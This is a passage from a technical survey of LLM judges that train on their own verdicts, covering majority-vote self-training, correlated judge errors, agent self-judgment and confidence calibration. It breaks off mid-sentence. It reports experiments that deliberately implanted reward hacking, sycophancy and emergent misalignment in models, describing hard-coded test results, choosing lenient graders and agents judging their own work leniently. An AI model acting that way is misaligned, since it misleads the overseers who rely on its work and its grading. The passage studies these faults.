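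The proof by He and colleagues also shows what happens to good rationales. In the limit, every output that reaches the majority answer becomes more likely by the same factor, whether its reasoning is sound or not, and every other output disappears. Take the earlier judge that finds a factual error in 40 percent of its rationales and then usually gives a 2, but otherwise usually gives a 4. Its most common score is 4, with probability 0.58. Among the judgments with that score, the share that found the error is

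$$\frac{0.4\times 0.1}{0.58}=0.07$$

Training on the majority score therefore reduces the share of rationales that find the error from 40 to 7 percent, and the judge loses the ability that would have corrected its score. If an outside label gives the correct score, 2, training on that label would raise the share to 86 percent by the same calculation (0.4 × 0.9 / 0.42 = 0.86).

Training a judge on its own labels also removes the disagreement between runs that could have shown a user the judge was unsure. Before training, the two kinds of rationale lead to different scores when the judge is run repeatedly. After training, every run gives a 4 with an explanation.

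### What selection by outside labels changes

An outside label can favour a judgment that the judge rarely writes, provided that the judge writes it at least once. On a biased pair in the worked case, each sample is right with probability 0.3. The chance that ten samples include both a right and a wrong judgment is

$$1-0.7^{10}-0.3^{10}=0.97$$

With a correct label, DPO or GRPO can make the right judgment more likely even when most of the judge's samples are wrong. If the label comes from a majority vote over those samples instead, training will usually reinforce the wrong judgment.

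A majority vote among models can miss answers that some of them get right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model was right. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. The wrong answers were far from random, because when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

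A second judge can also supply outside labels, but these help only if its errors differ from the first judge's. Yang and colleagues analysed two models that each train on the other's majority vote. Both end up right on an item if their initial probabilities of being right add up to more than 1, and wrong if the sum is less than 1. A judge with a 0.3 probability of being right needs a partner above 0.7. A partner at 0.6 would have become right by training on its own votes, but becomes wrong when paired with this judge.

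Different judges often share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They estimate the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as $n$ judges with average error correlation $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

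The ten judges together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The equivalent number of independent judges describes how much the votes vary, not how accurate their majority is. Combining strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence than either group alone, though the three strong judges had the most accurate majority on the main test.

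Outside labels also become less useful the longer a judge trains on its own majority votes. After one round of this training, the judge in the worked case is right on only 10 percent of its samples of a biased pair, and the chance that ten samples include a right judgment falls from 97 to 65 percent. After two rounds, that chance is below 1 percent. Developers with correct labels then have almost no right judgments to select, unless they supply some by other means, such as the truthful hints in Con-J.

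## Experiments on models trained with their own judgments

In theory, a model that trains on its own labels becomes more consistent, whether or not those labels are correct. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which one model writes answers, scores them and trains on the result. Later experiments have measured how self-training affects a model's faults. Others have used a model's own verdicts to train agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

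### Models with known faults

It is hard to tell whether self-training has made an ordinary model's faults better or worse, because nobody knows exactly what faults the model had before. Africa and Mani therefore deliberately trained faults into models. In 602 runs on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they fine-tuned a model on bad examples until it showed the fault, then trained it again to be consistent with itself. In most runs, they did this by fine-tuning the model on its own answers to new prompts. They measured how often the fault appeared before and after this second round.

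The four faults included reward hacking, emergent misalignment and reliance on a spurious correlation. Models with reward hacking learned to exploit loopholes in a task, for instance by hard-coding the expected test results or choosing the most lenient of several graders. Models with emergent misalignment learned to give risky financial advice and then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A third group learned to treat restaurant reviews as positive because they mentioned the ambiance.

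The task used to measure the fourth fault, sycophancy, is the closest to a judge's work, because the model is in effect judging a user's answer. The user proposes a wrong greatest common divisor for two numbers and asks whether it is right. The sycophancy rate is the share of these wrong answers that the model accepts. About 20 training examples were enough to create this fault, and in all of them the user's answer was correct and the model confirmed it.

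The table shows the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Plain self-training is the control.

| Method | Training answers | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | the model's most likely answer | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | the most probable of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
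| Diverse decoding | the best of three answers, chosen by a separate ranking model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | only answers that agree with one given in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | the model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | one answer, with the model's own score in front | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |

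Reward hacking fell with every method, while sycophancy rose with four of the five methods that do more than plain self-training. In the self-rewarding runs, the model wrote one answer, scored it from 0 to 5 and trained on the answer and score together, without any selection. The 6.0-point rise therefore doesn't show what happens when a model trains only on the answers it rates highest.

Two further methods train a model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. One works on the model's output and the other on its internal activations. They reduced reward hacking by 48.5 and 55.2 points respectively, but raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8. The rise makes sense because the models' answers were already often sycophantic, even without the cue.

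The large falls in reward hacking are weak evidence of improvement, because the models may have lost the ability to exploit loopholes along with most of their other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent, models trained with these two methods averaged 26 and 28 percent, compared with about 52 percent for the other methods.

Reducing one fault also didn't make the models safer in general. On StrongREJECT, a test of how far a model complies with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 (higher is worse), and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

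### Whether selection causes the sycophancy

Africa and Mani attribute the drop in reward hacking to retraining on a model's own answers, and the rise in sycophancy to scoring, selecting or revising those answers. The averages in the table fit this explanation, since plain self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged.

The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks from the averages, because results varied widely between runs. For self-refinement, the standard deviation of the change in sycophancy was 16.8 points, more than twice the average change. Sycophancy fell in 24 percent of runs with self-refinement or self-rewarding and in 30 percent of runs with plain self-training. When the researchers compared runs that used the same model and random seed, neither self-refinement nor self-rewarding differed significantly from plain self-training.

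Only multi-view did, raising sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control, and this result was barely significant even before correcting for the number of comparisons. It is still the cleanest comparison, because both methods start from the model's most likely answers and multi-view only drops those that fail the agreement check. The check may favour routine confirmations, because "Yes, that's right" means the same in any format, while a worked correction gives the model more chances to contradict itself.

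### When choosing the highest score amplifies a fault

Choosing the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty. Africa and Mani prove this as follows. Let $S$ be the score of a candidate answer and let $M$ be 1 if the answer shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The function

$$\eta(s)=P(M=1\mid S=s)$$

gives the share of faulty answers among those with score $s$. Draw $k$ independent candidates for one prompt and keep the one with the highest score, $S_{(k)}$. Ties are broken at random, so the kept answer is faulty with probability

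$$P(M^*=1)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(S_{(k)})\bigr]$$

The highest of $k$ scores is at most $t$ only if all $k$ are, which has probability $P(S\le t)^k$. More candidates therefore raise the highest score, and the share of faulty answers rises or falls with $\eta$. If $\eta$ is flat, selection doesn't change that share.

A judge can be accurate overall and still amplify one fault. Suppose its ratings track correctness well on most questions, but it also gives higher ratings to answers that agree with the user. When the user is wrong, it rates answers that repeat the mistake above correct ones.

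The condition is also useful in practice because a team can estimate $\eta$ before training by labeling a sample of answers for the fault, sorting them by score, and checking whether the fault becomes more common as scores rise.

When Africa and Mani made this check, most of the curves were nearly flat. For reward hacking in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the share of faulty answers ranged only from 47 to 56 percent across the scores. If the share rose evenly over that range, choosing the best of three candidates would raise the fault rate by only about two points. Yet reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter models rose by an average of 23 points, most of which selection can't explain.

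Varying the number of candidates points the same way. With a single candidate there is nothing to select, so any change must come from training on the model's own answers. For reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Method | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
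| Diverse decoding | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

(These are probably relative changes. The starting rate was 22.8 percent, and a related experiment with the same starting rate reports a fall of 39 percent, which would be impossible in percentage points.)

Most of the benefit appeared without any selection. With self-rewarding, the benefit shrank as the model had more candidates to choose from, and disappeared with eight. None of the three methods changed steadily in one direction, as the condition predicts when the score is related to the fault.

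The curve had a clear slope in one case, reward hacking in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where the highest-scoring candidates were faulty less often than the lowest-scoring ones. Under the condition, reward hacking should then fall, and it did, by an average of 14.9 points. The paper's appendix describes the same curve as a sign of amplification, apparently because the plot runs from the highest scores to the lowest.

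### Why the faults respond differently

If selection isn't the main cause, something about the faults themselves must explain why one shrinks and another grows. Africa and Mani suggest that retraining preserves consistent behaviour and weakens behaviour that varies. In their experiments, sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward-hacking answers varied greatly. Some repeated a question to satisfy a word count, and others tried to guess the test cases.

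To measure this, the researchers compared the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. That supports the idea only indirectly, because a difference between two models isn't the same as variation within one. The sycophancy prompts were also all short arithmetic questions, which leave little room for variation whether or not the model is sycophantic.

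The results for larger models fit the explanation only with an extra assumption. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, though it usually fell in smaller ones. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2 points. The researchers suggest that a larger model exploits loopholes more coherently, so retraining preserves the behaviour. They used only one random seed at this size and didn't test the suggestion separately.

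The explanation implies that training a judge on its own verdicts should reduce its occasional errors but would preserve stable habits, such as approving any answer that looks confident.

### The role of instruction tuning

The rise in sycophancy came mostly from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, where sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned version, it fell by 0.2. Reward hacking fell by similar amounts in both, 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

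These figures also show how little happened elsewhere. Across all five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the average rise in sycophancy was 4.2 points. If one model contributed 19.8 and another −0.2, the other three must have averaged about

$$\frac{5\times 4.2-19.8+0.2}{3}\approx 0.5$$

points. Sycophancy rose in most runs, but for most models it didn't rise by much.

Africa and Mani say that training on human feedback may change how a model's scores relate to its faults, but they didn't test this. Alternatively, the instruction-tuned model may have had little room to get worse, because the average sycophancy rate was already 77.6 percent before the models trained on their own answers. Either way, the result matters for developers who fine-tune base models themselves, since they may apply self-training to a model before training it on any human feedback.

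### An outside scorer gave the same pattern

Africa and Mani tested whether these problems would disappear if a separately trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the answers. The faulty model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the faulty model was then trained on that answer.

Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 15 of 20. Sycophancy rose very consistently, falling in only two runs, but the average increase was only 1.5 points, smaller than with most of the other methods.

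If every candidate from a sycophantic model confirms the user's wrong answer, even a perfect scorer can't pick a correct one. A reward model that doesn't compute the greatest common divisor itself may also score a polite, fluent confirmation above a correct answer. A scorer that checks the arithmetic would help, provided some candidates are correct.

Using answers from a stronger model didn't help either. In another experiment, the researchers replaced half of the model's training answers with answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and reward hacking fell by only 2.4 percent, compared with 24.9 percent when the model trained only on its own answers. When the replacements came from a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, reward hacking fell by 39.0 percent, compared with 19.5 percent without replacements. The 24.9 and 19.5 percent figures should be equal because those runs used the same kind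 of data, so differences of about five points may be chance, but the gap between 2.4 and 39.0 is much larger.

### An agent that flags its own bad steps

In other experiments, a model's judgments of its own work became more reliable. In *StraTA*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to act as agents in simulated households, online shops and science experiments. The agent writes a short strategy and then acts on it. After each attempt, the same model rereads all its steps and flags those that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task. Each flagged step carries a penalty of 0.1, while completing the task gives a reward of up to 1.

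Xue and colleagues checked the flags by having GPT-5.5 judge the same steps in 200 attempts from the start of training and 200 from training step 50.

| | Start of training | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-5.5 | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Share of the agent's flags that GPT-5.5 agreed with | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Share of GPT-5.5's flags that the agent also made | 74.1% | 89.2% |

Agreement can rise because the mix of cases changes, and the figures in the table imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 62 percent of the steps at the start but only 31 percent at step 50. They also imply that the agent improved on both kinds of step. The share of bad steps it missed fell from 26 to 11 percent, and the share of good steps it wrongly flagged fell from about 30 to 10 percent. With the original mix of good and bad steps, its agreement at step 50 would still have been about 90 percent.

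However, the later attempts may have been easier to judge. An agent that has learned to find the right shelf and pick up the right object leaves a clearer record than one that wanders around. The comparison also stops at step 50, although training continued to step 150, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

The way Xue and colleagues used the judgments probably helped keep them reliable. The main reward came from the simulated environment, which checked whether the agent had completed the task. The model earned no reward for its judgments, so training didn't directly encourage it to produce any particular verdict. The model could avoid penalties by acting better, although a change in its weights that made its judgments more lenient would also have reduced the penalties.

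A larger penalty made the results worse. These are the success rates of a 3-billion-parameter agent:

| Penalty for a flagged step | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 87.1% | 61.8% |

With a penalty of 0.1, self-judgment added almost nine points in the online shop but almost nothing in the household tasks. When the penalty was 1, a single flag could cancel the whole reward for completing the task, and the agent did worse in the shop than it did without self-judgment.

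The researchers also looked for agents that had learned to appear to follow their strategy without making progress. GPT-5.5 checked 200 attempts in each of these two environments without seeing the agent's own flags. It called 1.5 percent of the household attempts and 3 percent of the shopping attempts suspicious and found no clear case of deception.

### An agent that replaces a stronger judge

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, relied on judgments much more heavily, because the reward used no check of whether the agent had completed its task. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for things like music and payments. For each task, a judge writes a list of criteria and marks each attempt as passing or failing them. When the task is to follow every indie artist in the user's playlists, one criterion is that the agent used only the user's own playlists.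 An attempt with $p$ passes and $f$ fails earns

$$R=\frac{p-f}{p+f}$$

so six passes and two fails give 0.5.

GPT-5.4 was the judge in the main experiment, but in another the agent judged its own attempts. It judged each attempt three times, reasoning before each verdict, and a criterion counted as passed only if the agent marked it as passed all three times. The table shows the average share of tasks completed across three runs and the share completed in all three.

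| Source of the reward | AppWorld, average | AppWorld, all three runs | Harder AppWorld tasks, average | Harder AppWorld tasks, all three runs | Bank customer service (τ-bench), average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4% | 47.6% | 49.7% | 31.7% | 15.8% |
| Tests of the real outcome | 80.0% | 63.3% | 59.9% | 40.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4's verdicts | 85.3% | 72.8% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
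| The agent's own verdicts | 81.1% | 65.5% | 61.0% | 36.9% | 21.1% |

The agent that judged itself clearly improved, and did about as well on average as one that learned from tests of the real outcome. It also cut the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316. But this doesn't show that its verdicts were as good as real outcomes, because the runs with a judge spread the reward over the steps that each criterion concerned, whereas the run with outcome tests gave every step the same reward. In a separate run, even random rewards raised the average on AppWorld to 74.0 percent, so not all of the improvement came from the content of the verdicts.

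The comparison with GPT-5.4 is fairer because both training runs spread rewards in the same way. Self-judgment lowered the score by 4.2 points on the ordinary tasks. On the harder ones, it barely lowered the average score, but the agent was less dependable, completing 36.9 percent of tasks in all three runs, compared with 43.9 percent with GPT-5.4.

### How lenient the agent's verdicts were

Gandhi and colleagues compared the agent's verdicts with GPT-5.4's by sending all the judging requests from the GPT-5.4 run to the agent as it had been one training step earlier. The two agreed on 89.4 percent of 60,689 verdicts. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0 percent.

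In nearly all of the disagreements, the agent was more lenient than GPT-5.4. It passed 30.4 percent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3 percent of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. The agent became more lenient during training, wrongly passing 22.1 percent of the failed criteria in the first quarter and 34.9 percent in the last.

Overall agreement barely showed this change, falling from 90.8 to 89.0 percent. GPT-5.4 failed 31.5 percent of the criteria in the first quarter and 23.8 percent in the last, so the wrong passes made up about

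$$0.315\times 0.221=7.0\%$$

of all verdicts in the first quarter and

$$0.238\times 0.349=8.3\%$$

in the last. A team that tracked only agreement would have missed most of the growing leniency.

This leniency can't have come from the agent training on its own verdicts, because in this run it learned from GPT-5.4's verdicts. Gandhi and colleagues report that the criteria required finer distinctions as the agent improved. The agent may also have learned to fail in less noticeable ways. The replay can't distinguish self-preference from general leniency, because the agent judged only its own attempts.

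The researchers consider leniency the less harmful error. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so a judge that wrongly passes all of them gives no training signal but doesn't favor the wrong one. This is true only if the judge misses the same failure in every attempt. If it detects a failed payment in one attempt but misses it in another that describes the payment confidently, the second gets a higher reward without being any better.

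These figures come from single verdicts given without prior reasoning. The agent that trained on its own verdicts reasoned first and required three passes, a stricter procedure meant to counter the leniency. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the agent completed 61.0 percent with this procedure and 54.3 percent with a simpler one.

Deciding what to check was harder for the agent than checking it. When the agent wrote its own criteria, they covered only 21 percent of GPT-5.4's. The right comparison is 43 percent, the share of GPT-5.4's criteria for one attempt that were covered by its criteria for another attempt at the same task. When the agent had to merge several lists into one, it kept 80 percent of the criteria GPT-5.4 kept, but ended up with 15.3 criteria per task instead of 6.3. Many of the extra criteria added nothing to the training signal because every attempt passed them.

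### Fixed and moving judges

When a model judges its own work during training, developers can use either the current model or a frozen copy from the start of training as the judge. The frozen copy applies the same standard throughout, while the current model can become a better judge as it trains. However, any bias the current model picks up feeds back into its next labels.

Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, compared the two using a rating based on what a response lacks. The judge writes down what is missing, and a separate model turns the response and this critique into vectors. The rating is the cosine similarity between the vectors, or 1 if nothing is missing. The idea is that when a critique has little in common with the response, the response is missing a lot.

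Researchers trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of the model's own responses. GPT-4o-mini then compared 1,000 responses from each trained version with responses from the original model.

| Judge during training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.9% |
| Scores from 1 to 10 | 50.1% |
| Critique, moving judge | 51.3% |
| Critique, frozen judge | 52.0% |

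The frozen judge did better by seven comparisons in 1,000, which is well within chance. None of the models was significantly better than the original. The frozen judge also led to a lower training loss, but that only shows the model learned to fit the judge's preferences more closely.

The scores from 1 to 10 failed because both responses got the same score in 43 percent of pairs, so the model could learn nothing from those pairs. The critique-based rating tied in only 2 percent, but fewer ties don't make a rating more accurate. A critique that repeats much of the response will be similar to it even if it describes a serious omission.

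The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether it is better to keep the judge fixed or update it. In RecurSE, updating the copy that rated the judge's reasoning worked clearly better than freezing it.

### How a critic's habits build up

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly, in an experiment with image models, what a moving standard can do to a systematic bias. A critic, which was a separate model that can read images, looked for mistakes in generated pictures. When it found one, such as three brown monkeys where the prompt asked for four, it wrote a more explicit prompt. A copy of the image model, called the teacher, was given the new prompt, and the image model learned to match the teacher's output while being given only the original prompt.

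The critic usually did more than correct the mistake. It expanded prompts of about 10 words to between 22 and 25, and in 59 to 74 percent of its revisions it added an unrequested setting or lighting. For example, a revision might place the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset.

To measure the effect of such habits, Li and colleagues told the critic to add warm sunset light to every revised prompt, without changing how it identified mistakes. Before training, 2.2 percent of the images from one model, SD3.5-M, showed a sunset. With a frozen teacher, the share passed 80 percent by the fifth round. In a version that replaced the teacher with the newly trained model after each round, the share reached 98 percent within two rounds. The images matched their prompts hardly any better than before, and in some cases worse.

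The habit outweighed the correction because the user's prompt and the critic's revised prompt both asked for four monkeys. The main difference between them was the scenery the critic had added, so that is mostly what the image model learned. The researchers estimate that when the model was laying out the overall image, only 5.7 percent of the training signal (measured by its squared size) pointed in the direction of the actual correction. Freezing the teacher slowed the spread of the habit but didn't stop it, because the critic kept adding sunsets to new prompts.

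The researchers used a separate model as the critic and planted its habit, so the experiment doesn't show a model reinforcing its own taste. But the mechanism doesn't depend on where the habit comes from. A judge that praises tidy structure in every critique might also pass on that preference, even if it identifies the real mistakes too.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the critic but cancels out the scenery it adds. The critic leaves a gap in its new prompt, and the method fills the gap once with the correct detail and once with the mistake, giving "four brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset" and "three brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset". The image model learns only from the difference between the two. Sunsets stayed below 4 percent of images, and the model's images matched their prompts better. DPO on a judge's own judgments cancels shared phrasing in a similar way,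 but it doesn't protect against habits that appear more often in the chosen judgments than in the rejected ones.

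## Correcting a judge's confidence with outside labels

A judge that trains on its own verdicts can become more certain without becoming more accurate. A team can use outside labels to correct the judge's confidence without changing its verdicts. The team measures how often the judge is right when it gives a particular signal, such as a stated confidence of 90 percent, and uses that frequency as the corrected confidence. This works whether or not the judge's rationale is sound.

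### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

A linear probe uses the judge's internal state as the signal. Radharapu and colleagues had each judge reason about a pair of responses, mention any doubts and give a verdict. They then recorded the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the network. These form a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers, which depends on both responses and on everything the judge has written. The probe computes

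$$c=w\cdot h+b$$

and cuts off values below 0 or above 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the judge itself doesn't change. The loss is the Brier score, with $c$ as the confidence in the verdict.

The training data were 4,000 labelled pairs from PPE. Half were labelled with human preferences, and each pair in the other half had one correct and one incorrect response. The table shows the ECE for an ordinary Llama model with a judging prompt and for J1, the judge of the same size trained by reinforcement learning.

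| Test pairs | Llama 70B: stated | Llama 70B: vote share | Llama 70B: probe | J1 70B: stated | J1 70B: vote share | J1 70B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correct answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |

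On the first three sets, the probe had by far the lowest ECE, and it needed only one run of the judge, compared with ten for vote share.

Radharapu and colleagues report that fine-tuned and prompted judges were similarly calibrated despite their different accuracy. This holds for the pair in the table when the probe estimates confidence. Averaged over the five parts of PPE's correct-answer pairs, Llama was right 65 percent of the time and J1 73 percent, but their ECEs differed by less than 0.01. For stated confidence on the same pairs, fine-tuning lowered ECE for the 70-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.174 to 0.213 for the 8-billion-parameter judge.

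The probe was hardly better than stated confidence at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random right verdict gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On JudgeBench with Llama, the probe scored 0.581 and stated confidence scored 0.580. With J1, the scores were 0.632 and 0.620. The lower ECE therefore came mainly from a more realistic overall level of confidence.

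On RewardBench, the probes were underconfident. J1 was right on 94 percent of these easier pairs, so an ECE of 0.140 suggests that its probe's confidence averaged about 80 percent. Radharapu and colleagues consider underconfidence desirable in fields like medicine and law, where false certainty is harmful. They add that an overconfident judge looks well calibrated when nearly all its verdicts are right.

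The caution may also come from the training data. J1 was right on roughly 70 percent of PPE pairs, and a probe fitted to them will tend to give confidence near that figure on other data. JudgeBench doesn't test this, because J1's accuracy there was similar, at 67 percent. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes don't consistently transfer between subjects, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics.

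A probe can also miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on models that answered factual questions. The probes could separate questions a model knew the answer to from those it didn't, but they were much worse at identifying the correct answer among several to the same question. On multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's confidence was still 0.67. A probe would probably have as much trouble detecting the errors of a judge that always prefers the longer response.

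Probes need access to activations, which commercial models don't offer. Xi and colleagues avoided this by training the model to state the probe's confidence itself. They took the model's own reasoning texts, replaced the confidence numbers with the probe's and left everything else unchanged. After fine-tuning on 10,000 such texts, Qwen3-14B's ECE on three unfamiliar data sets was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model. When the texts kept the model's original confidence numbers, the same training gave 0.522. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the probe's numbers, which the researchers had derived from outside labels.

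### Fitting a map from stated to corrected confidence

A simpler correction uses only the number the judge states. With some labelled judgments, a team can fit a map from stated confidence $c$ to corrected confidence $\hat c$. The two most common maps are temperature scaling and Platt scaling:

$$\hat c=\sigma\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat c=\sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(c)+b\bigr)$$

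Here $\operatorname{logit}(c)=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, and its inverse $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. With $T=3$, a stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and 0.7 becomes 0.57. Temperature scaling leaves 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling can also shift all confidences up or down through $b$.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that corrections fitted to a small number of human annotations, including plain logistic regression, improved an LLM judge's accuracy and the fit of its predicted probabilities, and reduced its calibration error. Giving the judge human-rated examples in its prompt worked less well.

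A strictly increasing map keeps the judgments in the same order. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted Platt map was increasing for all 22 combinations of model and task. In an extreme case from *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for one model on medical questions was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences between 0.5 and 1 into the range from 0.50 to 0.62. A company that sends the least certain tenth of its cases to reviewers would send the same cases before and after such a correction, but a company that sends every case below 90 percent confidence would now send all of them.

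Changing how a judge's verdicts rank by confidence requires more information than the confidence it states. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human scores to train a model that predicts when each of ten judges will come close to the human score. The model uses features of the judged texts, such as length, readability and topic, but not the judges' rationales.

### Whether the map carries over to a new domain

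A map fitted on one kind of item may not suit another. Xi and colleagues fitted a flexible increasing map to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on trivia questions, where it reduced ECE to 0.013. On the three other data sets, the same map reduced ECE only from 0.542 to 0.274, because it couldn't correct for the drop in the model's accuracy from 73 percent on the trivia questions to 26 percent on these data sets.

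In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested this systematically for judges. Eight small models saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and stated the probability that the candidate was correct, without giving a rationale. The researchers fitted a map to 24 answers from one of eight domains, such as grade-school mathematics or summarization, and applied it to 24 answers from another, for a total of 448 transfers. The last column shows how often the map worsened the Brier score.

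| Map | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new domain were thus more useful than ten times as many from elsewhere. But the judges were so overconfident that almost any reduction in their confidence helped. Their average Brier score was 0.414 before correction, and the best map lowered it to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always stating 50% confidence.

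This also helps explain why Platt scaling transferred worse. If a judge's confidence scores carry little information, the best Platt map is a constant equal to the share of correct answers in the old domain. About a fifth of the maps were nearly constant. If that share was 90 percent and only 30 percent of answers in the new domain are correct, a constant map has a Brier score of 0.57 there. Temperature scaling instead moves an overconfident judge's scores towards 0.5, which is a safer error.

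Platt maps fitted in another domain hurt better judges more. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these maps worsened the Brier score in 55 percent of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while a Platt map fitted to 16 labels from the new domain improved it to 0.180.

Afrin and Shihab prove that similar accuracy in the old and new domains isn't enough to let a team skip the new labels. Accuracy here means the share of candidate answers that are correct. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to half of the answers and 0.75 to the rest, and these probabilities are exactly right in the old domain. Half of all answers are then correct. In a new domain, 75 percent of the answers rated 0.25 might be correct, and only 25 percent of those rated 0.75. Accuracy is still 50 percent, but every probability is wrong by 0.5.

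A large gap indicates a problem unless the judge's average confidence has shifted to match. In practice, however, the gap was only weakly correlated with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling (0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55). The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the candidate answers.

Because the judges gave no rationales, the study doesn't show whether a map stays accurate when the judge's reasoning changes. A new round of training can change that reasoning, so it seems safest to refit the map after every round.

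### Predicting another model's scores

Outside labels can also come from another model, which makes them cheap. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give the model's own answers. In the paper's method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, the model answers an open-ended request and then rates its answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

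Training alternates between two phases. The first uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that GPT-5.4 rates highly and self-ratings that match GPT-5.4's. The second replaces the model's self-ratings with GPT-5.4's and fine-tunes the model on those numbers alone, so that the answers don't change. Fifteen rounds used only 160 different requests.

The researchers measure what they call calibration by $(1-d/9)^2$, where $d$ is the average difference between the two sets of ratings. On HelpSteer2 requests, Qwen3-4B scored 0.632 before training and 0.731 after it, which means $d$ fell from about 1.8 points to 1.3. Reinforcement learning alone, with about 5,000 requests, reached 0.675.

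Zhang and colleagues conclude that the untrained model already had most of the ability. The 0.632 is only weak evidence for this, because a model that gave every answer the same ratings and was off by 1.8 points on average would score about as well. The improvement is more convincing because it also appeared when the reference ratings came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which had taken part in training.

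In the terms used here, this is score agreement with another model, and it says nothing direct about how often the judgments are right. Suppose that 80 percent of the answers GPT-5.4 approves are good, and 20 percent of those it rejects. A model that correctly predicts a 95 percent chance of approval should then give a probability of

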